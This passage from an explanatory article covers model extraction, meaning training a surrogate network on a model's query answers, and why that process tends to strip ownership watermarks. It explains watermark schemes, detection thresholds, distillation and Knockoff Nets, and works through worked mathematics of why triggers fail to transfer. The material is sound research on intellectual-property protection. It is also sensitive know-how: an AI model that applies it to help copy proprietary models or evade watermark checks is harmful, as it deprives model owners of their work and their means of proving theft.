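# Model extraction as a way of removing watermarks from neural networks

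## What is a model watermark, and when does it count as removed?

A watermark in a neural network is a secret mark that the owner builds in to recognise copies of the network later. Model extraction means training a separate model on the outputs of an existing one. The new model often learns the task without learning the watermark, so someone who can only send inputs to a watermarked model and read its outputs may still obtain a working copy that the owner cannot identify. The owner's watermarked model is called the source model, and a model derived from it is called a surrogate model.

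Trained models cost a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, considered a seller whose customers might share or resell a purchased network in breach of the licence. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, describe two similar cases from 2024 involving language models. In January an anonymous user uploaded a large model to a public repository, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a partner firm. Later that year the team behind the model Llama3-V withdrew it after admitting that they had derived it from another group's model without credit.

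A model can be copied from its answers alone, without a leaked file. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes them to three Chinese laboratories that were training their own models on the output. Seven months later, in a joint advisory on distillation campaigns (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of the same practice.

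The word "watermark" is also used, more commonly, for hidden signals in AI-generated text and pictures. In text, the signal may be a slight, secret bias in word choice, which a detector looks for to tell where a passage came from. The owner of a model watermark instead checks a suspect model for it, to tell where the model came from. Some methods train a signal into a model's parameters but use it to trace text, and Xu and colleagues class these by purpose, as text watermarks. They also warn that "fingerprint" used to mean a trait that a model has without any marking, but many recent papers use it for deliberate watermarks too.

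### Embedding and extracting

Most of the research on removing model watermarks concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its last layer produces one raw score $z_i$ per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\sigma(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

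An input's soft label is the full vector of probabilities, and its hard label is the most probable class. Two image datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "automobile" and "frog". ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

What an outsider can learn about a classifier depends on their access. White-box access exposes the parameters, the millions of numbers set by training, while black-box access only lets the outsider send inputs and read outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies that rent out models usually give customers black-box access, charging per query through an interface that hides both the parameters and the architecture (the arrangement of the layers).

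A common description of watermarking comes from Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a comparison of eleven watermarking schemes at the University of Waterloo. They reduce every scheme to two procedures:

- Embed takes a secret key, a message in the form of a string of bits, and a model, and returns a marked model.
- Extract takes the key and any model at all, and returns the message that it finds there.

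The key can be a set of images, a matrix of random numbers or both. A multi-bit scheme lets the owner choose the message, for instance a different serial number for each customer, while a zero-bit scheme records only that the mark is present. The owner checks a suspect model by running Extract on it and comparing the result with the original message.

Extract always returns something, even from a model unrelated to the owner, so the comparison has to allow for chance matches. The requirements that Lukas and colleagues list include robustness, which means that surrogates keep the message. They also include integrity, which means that a benign model, one trained without using the source model, does not appear to contain the message.

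### Two places to put a mark

The message can be embedded in the model's parameters or in its behaviour. This choice determines what access the owner will need in a dispute. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (2025) still treats the resulting split between white-box and black-box verification as one of the primary distinctions in the field.

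In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed was the first attempt to write a message into a network's parameters. They used one convolutional layer, which slides a set of small filters over the image. Somebody could reorder the filters without changing what the network computes, provided they reorder the next layer to match, so the message must not depend on the filters' order. The scheme therefore averages all the filters in the layer into one mean filter and writes it out as a list of numbers $w$, which had 576 entries in the main experiment.

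The secret key is a matrix $X$ of random numbers with one row for each bit of the message. To read bit $j$, the owner multiplies row $j$ with the mean filter entry by entry, adds up the products and looks at the sign:

$$b_j = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_i X_{ji}\, w_i \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The watermark is embedded during training by adding a second term to the loss function. The ordinary term penalises wrong classifications, and the new one penalises every bit whose sum lies on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. Training lowers both together. This works because a large network has far more parameters than its task requires, so many settings work about equally well, and the extra term only has to steer training towards one that also encodes the message.

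On CIFAR-10, Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits in a network during training and measured a test error of 7.97%, against 8.04% for the same network without a watermark. When they embedded the bits in an already trained network instead, the error had risen to 10.57% by the time every bit was correct. The watermark embedded during training had no bit errors after further training or after 65% of the watermarked layer's parameters were deleted. Deleting 80% flipped two of the 256 bits.

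The owner needs the suspect model's parameters to read this watermark, and a thief who only rents out access is unlikely to hand them over. Adi and colleagues instead put the watermark in the model's behaviour. They collected 100 abstract images that show none of the objects the classifier is meant to recognise, and gave each a random label. One swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". These images and their labels form the trigger set. During training, the owner adds two of them to every batch of ordinary examples until the network learns the random labels as well as the correct ones. Security researchers call such a planted response a backdoor and normally treat it as a threat.

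The watermark had a negligible effect on accuracy here too. An unmarked CIFAR-10 network classified 93.42% of the test images correctly and gave the owner's label on 7% of the triggers. A network trained with the triggers from the start reached 93.81% on the test images and 100% on the triggers. An unmarked network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, matched only 1% of the triggers, as expected from guessing among more labels. Verification takes 100 queries and needs only hard labels.

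Ownership claims based on a model's behaviour can be faked. Anyone can feed unusual pictures to someone else's model, record the labels it returns, and present the list as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues block this with a cryptographic commitment that the owner publishes in advance. The commitment hides the triggers and prevents the owner from changing them later.

Lukas and colleagues sort the schemes into four categories. Parameter-encoding schemes put the message into the weights, as Uchida's does, or into the activations of hidden layers, the intermediate values that the network computes on the way to its output. The remaining categories all use behaviour and differ in where the triggers come from:

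- In a model-independent scheme the owner can choose the triggers before any model exists. Adi's abstract images are the standard example.
- A model-dependent scheme needs the trained source model to produce them. Blackmarks, for instance, divides the classes into two groups and takes ordinary images from one group. It then alters them until the source model assigns them to the other. Such altered images are known as adversarial examples, and each carries one bit. The scheme known as Jia, after its first author, uses the source model to decide which classes to mark and where in the image to place a small trigger pattern.
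- An active scheme works while the model is in service. DAWN returns a false label for a small share of each customer's queries and keeps those queries as the trigger set.

### When a watermark counts as removed

A watermark can be partly removed, since a surrogate may reproduce the owner's chosen labels for some trigger inputs and miss others. The basic measure is the watermark success rate. For a trigger set, this is the share of trigger inputs on which a model gives the chosen label. For a message in the parameters, it is the share of bits recovered correctly. A model counts as carrying the watermark only if its success rate is at least a set value, called the decision threshold.

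A low threshold catches more surrogates but also accuses more benign models. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers behind the eleven schemes gave no usable method for setting one, so they estimated thresholds themselves. For CIFAR-10 they trained 30 unmarked models and generated 100 random keys per scheme, each with 100 triggers or bits. They ran Extract on every pairing of key and model, fitted a normal curve to the number of accidental matches, and put the threshold where the curve leaves 5% above it. For ImageNet they used 20 models. The results for five of the schemes, with the number of matches out of 100 that each threshold implies, were these:

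| Scheme | Category | CIFAR-10 threshold | Matches needed | ImageNet threshold | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | model independent | 0.1504 | 16 | 0.0066 | 1 |
| Jia | model dependent | 0.0518 | 6 | 0.1638 | 17 |
| Blackmarks | model dependent | 0.6225 | 63 | 0.8073 | 81 |
| DAWN | active | 0.1641 | 17 | 0.0061 | 1 |
| Uchida | parameter encoding | 0.5798 | 58 | 0.5817 | 59 |

If a suspect CIFAR-10 model gives the owner's label on only 16 of 100 abstract images, that is enough to establish Adi's watermark, but getting 60 of 100 bits right is not enough to establish a Blackmarks watermark.

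Chance explains most of the difference. A benign model that labels abstract images at random among ten classes will match the owner's labels about ten times in 100, with a standard deviation of three. A normal curve with those values leaves 5% of its area above $10 + 1.645 \times 3 \approx 14.9$ matches, very close to the measured threshold. A Blackmarks bit is a choice between two groups of classes, so a benign model gets about half of the bits right by luck. The same calculation then gives roughly 58 matches, which is Uchida's threshold. The Blackmarks threshold is higher, at 63, probably because Blackmarks uses adversarial examples, which sometimes mislead other models in the same way as the model they were made for.

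Because of these differences, a raw success rate is hard to interpret on its own. Lukas and colleagues therefore rescale each scheme's success rate so that its threshold falls at 0.5 and a perfect match stays at 1. On this scale, 16 matches for Adi score 0.51 and 60 for Blackmarks score 0.47.

The normal curve fits badly in the ImageNet column, where a single match out of 100 is enough for Adi. A benign model that guesses among 1,000 labels has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, of scoring at least one match, nearly double the 5% target. If the owner draws the labels at random, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution avoids this problem. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026), on classifiers that represent data as very long vectors, uses this calculation. With ten classes and 50 triggers, the owner needs 11 matches to limit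 false alarms to 1% of cases, and 14 to limit them to 0.1%. In 36,000 trials per dataset on models that did not carry the key being tested, the false alarm rate on handwritten digits was 0.925%, against a calculated 0.935%. *RandMark* (2026), a scheme for large vision models, also derives its threshold from a hypothesis test, which starts from the assumption that the suspect model has no watermark. Schemes built on adversarial examples can't set a threshold this way, because it is hard to predict how often the examples will mislead a benign model.

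For a watermark to count as removed, the surrogate must also still be good at the task. Otherwise, a thief could erase any watermark by setting every parameter to zero. Lukas and colleagues measure this by the stealing loss, which is the source model's test accuracy minus the surrogate's, in percentage points. They count an attack as successful when the surrogate's watermark success rate is below the decision threshold and the stealing loss is at most five points. Their source models classified 94.20% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so a surrogate had to reach 89.20%. On ImageNet, the source models reached 75.48%, so a surrogate needed 70.48%. The five-point limit is a convention, and it is fairly generous to the attacker on CIFAR-10, where a surrogate at the limit makes nearly twice as many mistakes as the source model.

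Whether a watermark counts as removed depends on the definition. In the formal scheme of Adi and colleagues, a model counts as marked only if it reproduces nearly all of the trigger labels. A surrogate that matched 40 of 100 would be clean by that rule, but clearly a copy by the threshold of 16. They also prove that an attacker with much less computing time than it takes to train an accurate model cannot remove the watermark. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough time and correctly labelled data can always train a fresh model without the backdoor. Lukas and colleagues put no limit on the attacker's computing, but they do limit the correctly labelled data, on the grounds that somebody with plenty of it would have no reason to steal a model.

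They distinguish three routes to removal:

- Input preprocessing leaves the stolen model as it is and alters every input on the way in, for instance by blurring or compressing the image, in the hope of spoiling the triggers.
- Model modification changes the source model's parameters, through further training or by deleting some of them.
- Model extraction trains a separate surrogate on inputs that the source model has labelled.

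The attacker needs the source model's parameters for the first two. Most forms of extraction require only black-box access, so any paying customer can attempt them. Extraction also differs because the surrogate starts with its own parameters rather than the source model's. Some watermark designers exclude extraction from their claims. *MeMark* (2026) marks the internal states of spiking neural networks, whose units signal in brief pulses. It makes no claim about a new model trained only on the marked model's ordinary outputs, since such a model may learn the task without the internal response that carries the mark.

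## How can a model be copied through its answers alone?

Engineers first trained one model on another's answers to save computing, and they owned both models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted small networks that needed little computing to run but performed like large ones. They built on work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who had compressed a large group of models into a single small one. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a small network trained normally misclassified 146 of the 10,000 test images, and a large network misclassified 67. When the small network was also trained to match the large network's outputs, it made only 74 errors. Hinton and colleagues called the method distillation. They suspected that the method had received little attention because people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its parameters,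 and they proposed thinking of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs.

Anyone who can query a model can sample its mapping from inputs to outputs, with or without the owner's consent. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, demonstrated this on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, many of which were simple. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, targeted deep image classifiers and assumed that the attacker doesn't know the architecture, the training data or what the classes mean. Both approaches were still in use in 2026, when *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* ran one attack of each kind in its experiments.

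### From queries to a surrogate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Gather inputs. They need no labels, and they may be domain data or a transfer set of unrelated images.
2. Send each input to the source model.
3. Store the input together with the answer, which may be a hard label or a soft label.
4. Train a surrogate on the stored pairs, as if the answers were the correct labels.

In the last step, the surrogate computes its own class probabilities $q$ for a stored input, and a loss function measures how far they are from the source model's answer. Training changes the surrogate's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times over all the pairs.

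For hard labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy. If the source model put the image in class $y$, and the surrogate gives that class the probability $q_y$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\ln q_y$$

This is zero when the surrogate is certain of class $y$, and it grows without limit as $q_y$ approaches zero. For soft labels, the loss has to compare two whole lists of probabilities, the source model's $p$ and the surrogate's $q$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence does this:

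$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i} = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i + \sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The first sum on the right is again a cross-entropy, with each class weighted by the source model's probability for it. The second sum depends only on the source model, so training the surrogate can't change it. So Orekondy and colleagues, who minimise the weighted cross-entropy, describe this as equivalent to minimising the divergence.

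A made-up example shows what a soft label adds. Suppose the source model receives a photograph of a pickup and considers three classes possible. Two surrogates, A and B, give these answers to the same photograph:

| | Source model | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| automobile | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| truck | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| frog | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Loss with the hard label "automobile" | | 0.36 | 0.36 |
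| Loss with the soft label (divergence) | | 0 | 0.32 |

With the hard label, A and B have the same loss, and training pushes both towards complete certainty that the picture shows an automobile. With the soft label, A already matches it exactly, while B has to learn that a pickup looks more like a truck than like a frog. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) explains that a soft label with high probabilities for several classes may also indicate that the image lies close to the boundary between them.

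Soft labels can even teach a surrogate about a class that it never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images on which they trained the small network. It then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. The network adds a constant to each class's score, and most of these errors occurred because the constant for 3 was too low. Raising it cut the errors on threes to 14, an accuracy of 98.6%. The small network had learned to recognise threes from the large network's answers, which showed how much other digits resembled a 3. The accuracy figure is somewhat flattering because they chose the size of the correction on the test set. Still, the result shows that a surrogate can pick up behaviour on inputs that nobody queried, and a watermark might conceivably transfer the same way.

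Withholding the probabilities makes extraction less effective but doesn't stop it. Orekondy and colleagues tested several restrictions on a classifier for 256 kinds of object. Surrogates trained on hard labels alone reached 76–84% of the accuracy of those trained on full soft labels. The figure rose to 91% with the two highest probabilities, 96% with the five highest, and 99% with all the probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

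### Temperature, and two meanings of "distillation"

A well-trained network is often so confident that its soft labels look almost like hard ones. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the network sees an image of a 2 and gives the class "3" a probability of one in a million ($10^{-6}$), and the class "7" one a thousand times smaller ($10^{-9}$). For a 2 in different handwriting, the order may be reversed. The difference says something about the shape of each digit, but numbers this small have almost no influence on the loss. Their remedy was to divide the raw scores $z_i$ by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

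$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T=1$ this is ordinary softmax, and higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. In the example, raising the temperature to $T=20$, the setting in the MNIST experiment, makes a 3 half as probable as a 2 and a 7 just over a third as probable as a 2. The small network trains at the same high temperature but runs at $T=1$ after training.

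Lukas and colleagues classify distillation as white-box because it rescales the source model's raw scores. An ordinary prediction service returns probabilities after softmax, not the raw scores. Every other extraction method in their comparison needs only black-box access.

The raw scores are not strictly necessary, though. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, define temperature in terms of the returned probabilities: raise each one to the power $1/T$, then rescale them all so that they add up to one. The result is the same, because

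$$p_i^{1/T} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\left(\sum_j e^{z_j}\right)^{1/T}}$$

and the denominator, being the same for every class, disappears in the rescaling. A customer who receives all the probabilities at high precision can therefore distil at any temperature. If the service rounds them to two decimals, a probability of $10^{-6}$ becomes zero, and no temperature brings it back. The white-box label thus describes the method as Hinton and colleagues wrote it down, and whether it applies in practice depends on what the service returns.

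Many authors use "distillation" more loosely. The thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) applies it to any transfer of knowledge from a cumbersome model to a convenient one, and notes that Hinton and colleagues meant something narrower. Orekondy and colleagues, by contrast, treat distillation as the special case of their own problem in which the attacker knows the task, has the source model's data and can see inside the model. AI companies that complain of "distillation attacks" use the broad sense, since the outsiders they accuse saw only outputs.

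### Variants of extraction

The methods that Lukas and colleagues compare differ in the network that the attacker starts with, the inputs and the form of the answers.

| Variant | Surrogate at the start | Inputs | Access, according to Lukas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | same architecture as the source model, random parameters | domain data | black-box |
| Cross-architecture retraining | different architecture, random parameters | domain data | black-box |
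| Transfer learning | network already trained on another task | domain data | black-box |
| Knockoff Nets | random parameters (pretrained in the original version) | transfer set | black-box |
| Distillation | new network, often smaller | domain data, with answers at a raised temperature | white-box |

Retraining is the basic form of the procedure. The cross-architecture version uses a surrogate with a different design from the source model, on the idea that it is less likely to take over the watermark. Lukas and colleagues used it to copy networks of the ResNet family into a DenseNet, which connects its layers differently. The surrogate can still perform the task well after such a change. Orekondy and colleagues copied a ResNet into the older VGG design and a VGG into a ResNet, with similar accuracy in both directions. The surrogate's architecture still matters somewhat, since larger and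 more complex surrogates did better in their tests and the small, old AlexNet did worst. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) attributes such transfers to a network's knowledge being encoded in its probability vectors as well as in its weights.

With transfer learning, the attacker builds the surrogate by downloading a network trained for a different purpose and continuing to train it on the source model's answers. This works because the early layers of an image classifier detect simple features, such as edges and textures, that are useful for many tasks. The attacker can freeze these layers or let them change only slowly. Transfer learning takes much less computing than training from scratch, and on small datasets it also takes less data.

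In Knockoff Nets the attacker has no data from the source model's domain. Orekondy and colleagues queried a classifier for 200 bird species with random photographs from ImageNet, whose 1,000 categories include only about 1% of those species. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so it had to spread its probabilities over the bird species whatever the photograph showed, and many of the labels made no sense. The surrogate still reached 89% of the source model's accuracy on photographs of birds. Across four source models, which classified birds, everyday objects, indoor scenes and stages of an eye disease, surrogates trained on random images from two unrelated collections reached 81–96% of the source model's accuracy. Surrogates of a commercial service that recognises facial characteristics reached 76–82% of the service's accuracy.

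Each of these surrogates began as a network pretrained on ImageNet, which made the copying easier. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), a re-examination of the attack, lists pretraining among the attack's assumptions, along with a service that returns the complete probability vector for every query. Lukas and colleagues instead train their Knockoff surrogates from random parameters, so their Knockoff Nets results are for a harder version of the attack than the original.

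They also test two more specialised forms of retraining. One trains the surrogate on deliberately altered images to make it resistant to adversarial examples. The other, smooth retraining, averages the source model's answers over several altered copies of each image. They designed it to counter owners who falsify some of the answers.

### Why query access is enough

Training changes a network by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. In extraction, all of these parameters belong to the surrogate. If $s_i$ is the surrogate's raw score for class $i$, the soft-label loss responds to it in a very simple way:

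$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = q_i - p_i$$

In the pickup example, surrogate B gave "truck" a probability of 0.05 where the source model gave 0.25. The difference is $-0.20$, so training raises the surrogate's score for "truck". For "frog" the difference is $+0.20$, so training lowers the score. The attacker then works backwards from these differences through the surrogate's layers to find how to change each parameter. The calculation uses only the numbers $p_i$ that the source model has already returned, so the attacker can finish training after losing access to that model.

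Model modification, unlike extraction, requires access to the model's parameters. Pruning deletes some of them, and fine-tuning continues training from their existing values, so somebody who has only the model's answers can do neither.

Black-box services differ in how much they reveal with each answer. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of access: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the few highest probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw scores. In a 2016 survey of commercial services, Tramèr and colleagues found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned precise confidence values as well as labels. Returning only the highest probabilities may not help the owner much. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, surrogates trained on only the five highest of 1,000 probabilities were about as accurate as those trained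 on all of them.

Extraction is also hard to block at the interface because the queries need not look unusual. Some attacks choose each new input based on earlier answers, which can leave a recognisable pattern. The basic procedure instead sends a fixed collection of ordinary images, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that defences that look for query patterns miss it. In *Decoder Gradient Shield*, An, Hua and colleagues (2025) likewise assume that an attacker copying a model that turns one image into another collects its outputs exactly as a normal user would.

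A thief who has the model's parameters can also use extraction, since, as Lukas and colleagues note, an attacker with white-box access can use every black-box method. The thief can then label any number of inputs without paying for queries or alerting the owner, and can use the model's raw scores for distillation. Extraction usually takes more data and computing than modifying the stolen model, but a modified model starts from the marked parameters, and some marks are hard to remove from them. For example, the message that Uchida and colleagues embedded had no bit errors after further training.

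### How exact is the copy?

A surrogate can resemble the source model in two ways, and Jagielski and colleagues separate them. Task accuracy is the probability that the surrogate $g$ gives the correct label $y$. Fidelity is the probability that it gives the same label as the source model $f$, whether that label is right or wrong:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[\arg\max_i g_i(x) = y\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr\big[\arg\max_i g_i(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)\big]$$

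The stealing loss compares accuracies, so it is a poor measure of fidelity. If the source model and the surrogate each misclassify 5.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but never the same ones, the stealing loss is zero even though the two models disagree on 11.6% of the images.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the attacker cares about. Tramèr and colleagues measured disagreement between the surrogate and the source model both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from all those the model accepts. The strictest standard is functional equivalence, where the surrogate returns the same output as the source model for every possible input.

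An attacker who wants a working product needs the surrogate to be accurate, whether or not it repeats the source model's mistakes. In their largest experiment, Jagielski and colleagues extracted a model that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. They used 10% of the ImageNet training images as queries and ignored the dataset's labels. The larger of their two surrogates had the correct class among its top five predictions for 84.81% of the test images, compared with 83.50% when they trained the same network on the dataset's labels. Fidelity, or agreement with the source model even where it is wrong, matters more to attackers who want to study the source model through the copy, for instance to construct adversarial examples that fool the original.

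A copy can be too faithful to remove a watermark. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same answer as the source model on every trigger, so it keeps the whole behavioural watermark. It may still lack a parameter watermark, which the owner writes into particular parameter values, because networks with different parameters can give the same answers. In many networks, for example, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all those leading out of it changes no output.

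Exact recovery is possible for some simple models. Logistic regression, which sorts inputs into two classes, computes the probability of one class as $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $\beta$ a constant. Rearranging this gives

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each query thus yields one linear equation. If the input has $d$ entries, the model has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ random queries are very likely to determine them all. Tramèr and colleagues used such equations to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The service uses the many-class version of the model. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. When a service returned only labels, they needed up to 100 times as many queries to copy some types of model, and these copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

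Jagielski and colleagues extended exact recovery to neural networks with one hidden layer. Many networks use units whose output is zero until their input passes a certain point and then rises in a straight line. The whole network's output is therefore made up of linear pieces, and each crease between two pieces is where one unit switches on or off. The researchers worked out the weights from the change of slope at the creases. For networks with up to 50,000 parameters, the copies agreed with the originals on all 10,000 MNIST test images, and at 100,000 parameters they differed on two. The method requires raw scores at very high numerical precision, and it doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, where creases from different layers mix and small errors build up. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) also treats a network as a mathematical function to be solved, without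 any training.

Surrogates that learn from examples are much less exact. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, and on graphics processors the arithmetic can also vary slightly between runs. To measure the effect, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted a model for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. Fidelity was 93.4% on the test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Giving the surrogate the same starting parameters and data order as the source model raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%. A learned surrogate therefore matches the source model closely on inputs typical of the task, but much less closely on other inputs.

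Triggers such as Adi's abstract images lie outside the task's data, so an attacker may be able to make a copy that matches the source model on the task but not on the watermark. To escape identification, however, the copy would have to disagree with the source model on the triggers far more often than the clothing surrogates did on random noise. If a CIFAR-10 surrogate agreed with its source model on abstract images about as often as those surrogates did on noise, it would reproduce about 60 of the owner's 100 labels, and 16 are enough to identify it as a copy.

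## Why does the watermark often stay behind?

Parameter watermarks do not transfer to the surrogate because it can give the source model's answers with entirely different parameters. Behavioural watermarks often do not transfer because the attacker never sends anything resembling a trigger, so the surrogate has no chance to learn the owner's labels.

### Watermarks in the parameters

A surrogate trained from scratch starts with random parameters, and the loss depends only on its outputs, so nothing steers training towards parameters that encode the owner's message. If the surrogate has the same architecture as the source model, the owner can still apply a key like Uchida's to the matching layer. But each bit will be correct only about half the time, as it would for any unrelated model, and that is not enough to reach the threshold. If the architecture differs, the owner may not be able to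 run the test at all. Lukas and colleagues point out that Uchida's key only fits a layer of the same shape as the marked one.

Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, gave an early demonstration on a small network for handwritten digits. They hid one message in the least significant bits of the parameters and another in the parameters' signs. Both could be read perfectly from the source model, but after distillation the extraction accuracy was zero for both, while test accuracy stayed at 98%. Random bits would match half the time, so zero presumably means that no usable message remained. The surrogate was trained on soft labels at a temperature of 5, and the messages were lost even though soft labels carry more information than hard ones.

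Yang and colleagues attributed the loss to redundancy. Existing schemes put the watermark in a large network's spare capacity, which is almost independent of the main task. Distillation preserves what the surrogate needs to perform the task accurately and drops the rest. They applied this explanation to both memorised triggers and messages in the parameters.

### Triggers that no query reaches

The clothing-image surrogates of Jagielski and colleagues agreed with their source model on about 60% of random-noise images. Surrogates often agree with the source model far less on triggers, and any explanation of why behavioural watermarks stay behind has to account for this difference.

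The difference is probably that the clothing model's outputs for noise were a by-product of features it had learned for clothes, while the source model gives a trigger its arbitrary label only because the owner trained it to. A surrogate that learns similar features will produce similar by-products, but it can learn the task perfectly without encountering any hint of the trigger's label.

A model with two inputs and two parameters shows the mechanism. Suppose the source model computes

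$$f(a,b) = 2a + 3b$$

where $a$ stands for everything that varies in ordinary data and $b$ for something that appears only in triggers. The trigger is the input $(0,1)$, and the source model answers 3. The attacker sends only ordinary inputs, so every query has $b=0$. The surrogate computes $g(a,b) = ua + vb$, and training adjusts $u$ and $v$ to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12 (g-f)^2$. The gradients are

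$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = (g-f)\,a, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = (g-f)\,b$$

Since $b$ is always zero, the gradient for $v$ is also zero, however large the error. Training brings $u$ to 2 and leaves $v$ unchanged. A surrogate that started with $u=v=0$ ends up computing $2a$, so it matches the source model exactly on every ordinary input but outputs 0 on the trigger.

The outcome depends on the queries and on the starting point:

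| Surrogate's initial $(u,v)$ | Queries | Function after training | Answer to the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,\,0)$ | always $b=0$ | $2a$ | 0 |
| $(0,\,0.4)$ | always $b=0$ | $2a+0.4b$ | 0.4 |
| $(0,\,0)$ | some with $b \neq 0$ | $2a+3b$ | 3 |
| $(2,\,3)$, the source model's own | always $b=0$ | $2a+3b$ | 3 |

In the second row, the surrogate keeps its initial value of $v$. The queries don't constrain its answer to the trigger, so the initial parameters determine that answer.

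One informative query can be enough to transfer the watermark. If the attacker sends $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the answers are 2 and 5, and only $v=3$ fits both. But training may take a long time to reach that value when $b$ is small. Suppose $b$ varies independently of $a$ and is typically a tenth of its size. The error in $v$ then shrinks about a hundred times more slowly than the error in $u$, because the rate depends on the square of the input. An attacker who stops when the surrogate is accurate on the task will have learned little about $b$.

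The same thing happens with any number of inputs. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied linear classifiers that learn from soft labels. They proved that a surrogate started at zero learns the projection of the source model's weights onto the span of the queries, meaning all the directions that can be built by adding and scaling queries. In the example, the weights are $(2,3)$, the queries span only the $a$ axis, and the projection is $(2,0)$. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* extends the result to any starting point. With $w_*$ for the source model's weights, $w_0$ for the surrogate's initial weights and $P$ for the projection onto the span of the queries, *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives the final weights as

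$$\hat{w} = w_0 + P\,(w_* - w_0)$$

The surrogate closes the gap to the source model only in directions that the queries cover.

Phuong and Lampert also proved that, with $d$ inputs to the model, $d$ random queries are enough to recover the weights exactly. Exact recovery would copy the watermark too, but the result assumes that the queries can vary in every direction. If all ordinary data have $b=0$, more queries from that data reveal nothing more about $b$.

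### Orthogonality and entanglement

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, turned a similar idea into a theorem and a measurement. Their Theorem 1 concerns a linear model with a parameter matrix $\theta$, whose inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$ satisfy $Y^\top = \theta X^\top$. The attacker sends queries $X_q$ and receives $Y_q^\top = \theta X_q^\top$. Suppose that every queried output is orthogonal to every output on the training data:

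$$y_q \cdot y^\top = 0 \quad \text{for all } y_q \in Y_q,\ y \in Y$$

The theorem then states that no parameter estimate $\hat\theta$ inferred from the queries can satisfy $\hat\theta X^\top = \theta X^\top$. Xiao and colleagues add that $X$ can also represent the watermark data, in which case the surrogate fails to reproduce the watermark.

The proof uses a pseudoinverse, a standard way of solving linear equations that may have many solutions, to estimate $\hat\theta$. The surrogate's output for any input is then a weighted sum of the answers the attacker has collected, so it can't equal a nonzero answer that is orthogonal to all of them.

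The printed condition is about outputs, and the two-input example doesn't meet it. Its outputs are single numbers, such as 2 for the query $(1,0)$ and 3 for the trigger, and their product is 6. The surrogate misses the trigger because the inputs are orthogonal, which makes all the weights in the sum zero. The proof also covers only the pseudoinverse estimate, which is the solution that training from zero would reach. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a surrogate that starts from the source model's parameters, as in the last row of the table.

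For deep networks, Xiao and colleagues measure how much the watermark overlaps with the task inside the source model. Let $\psi$ be a function that summarises a set of internal representations as one vector. At layer $l$, it gives a summary $r_l$ for the domain data and a summary $s_l$ for the watermark data. In this notation, they define entanglement as

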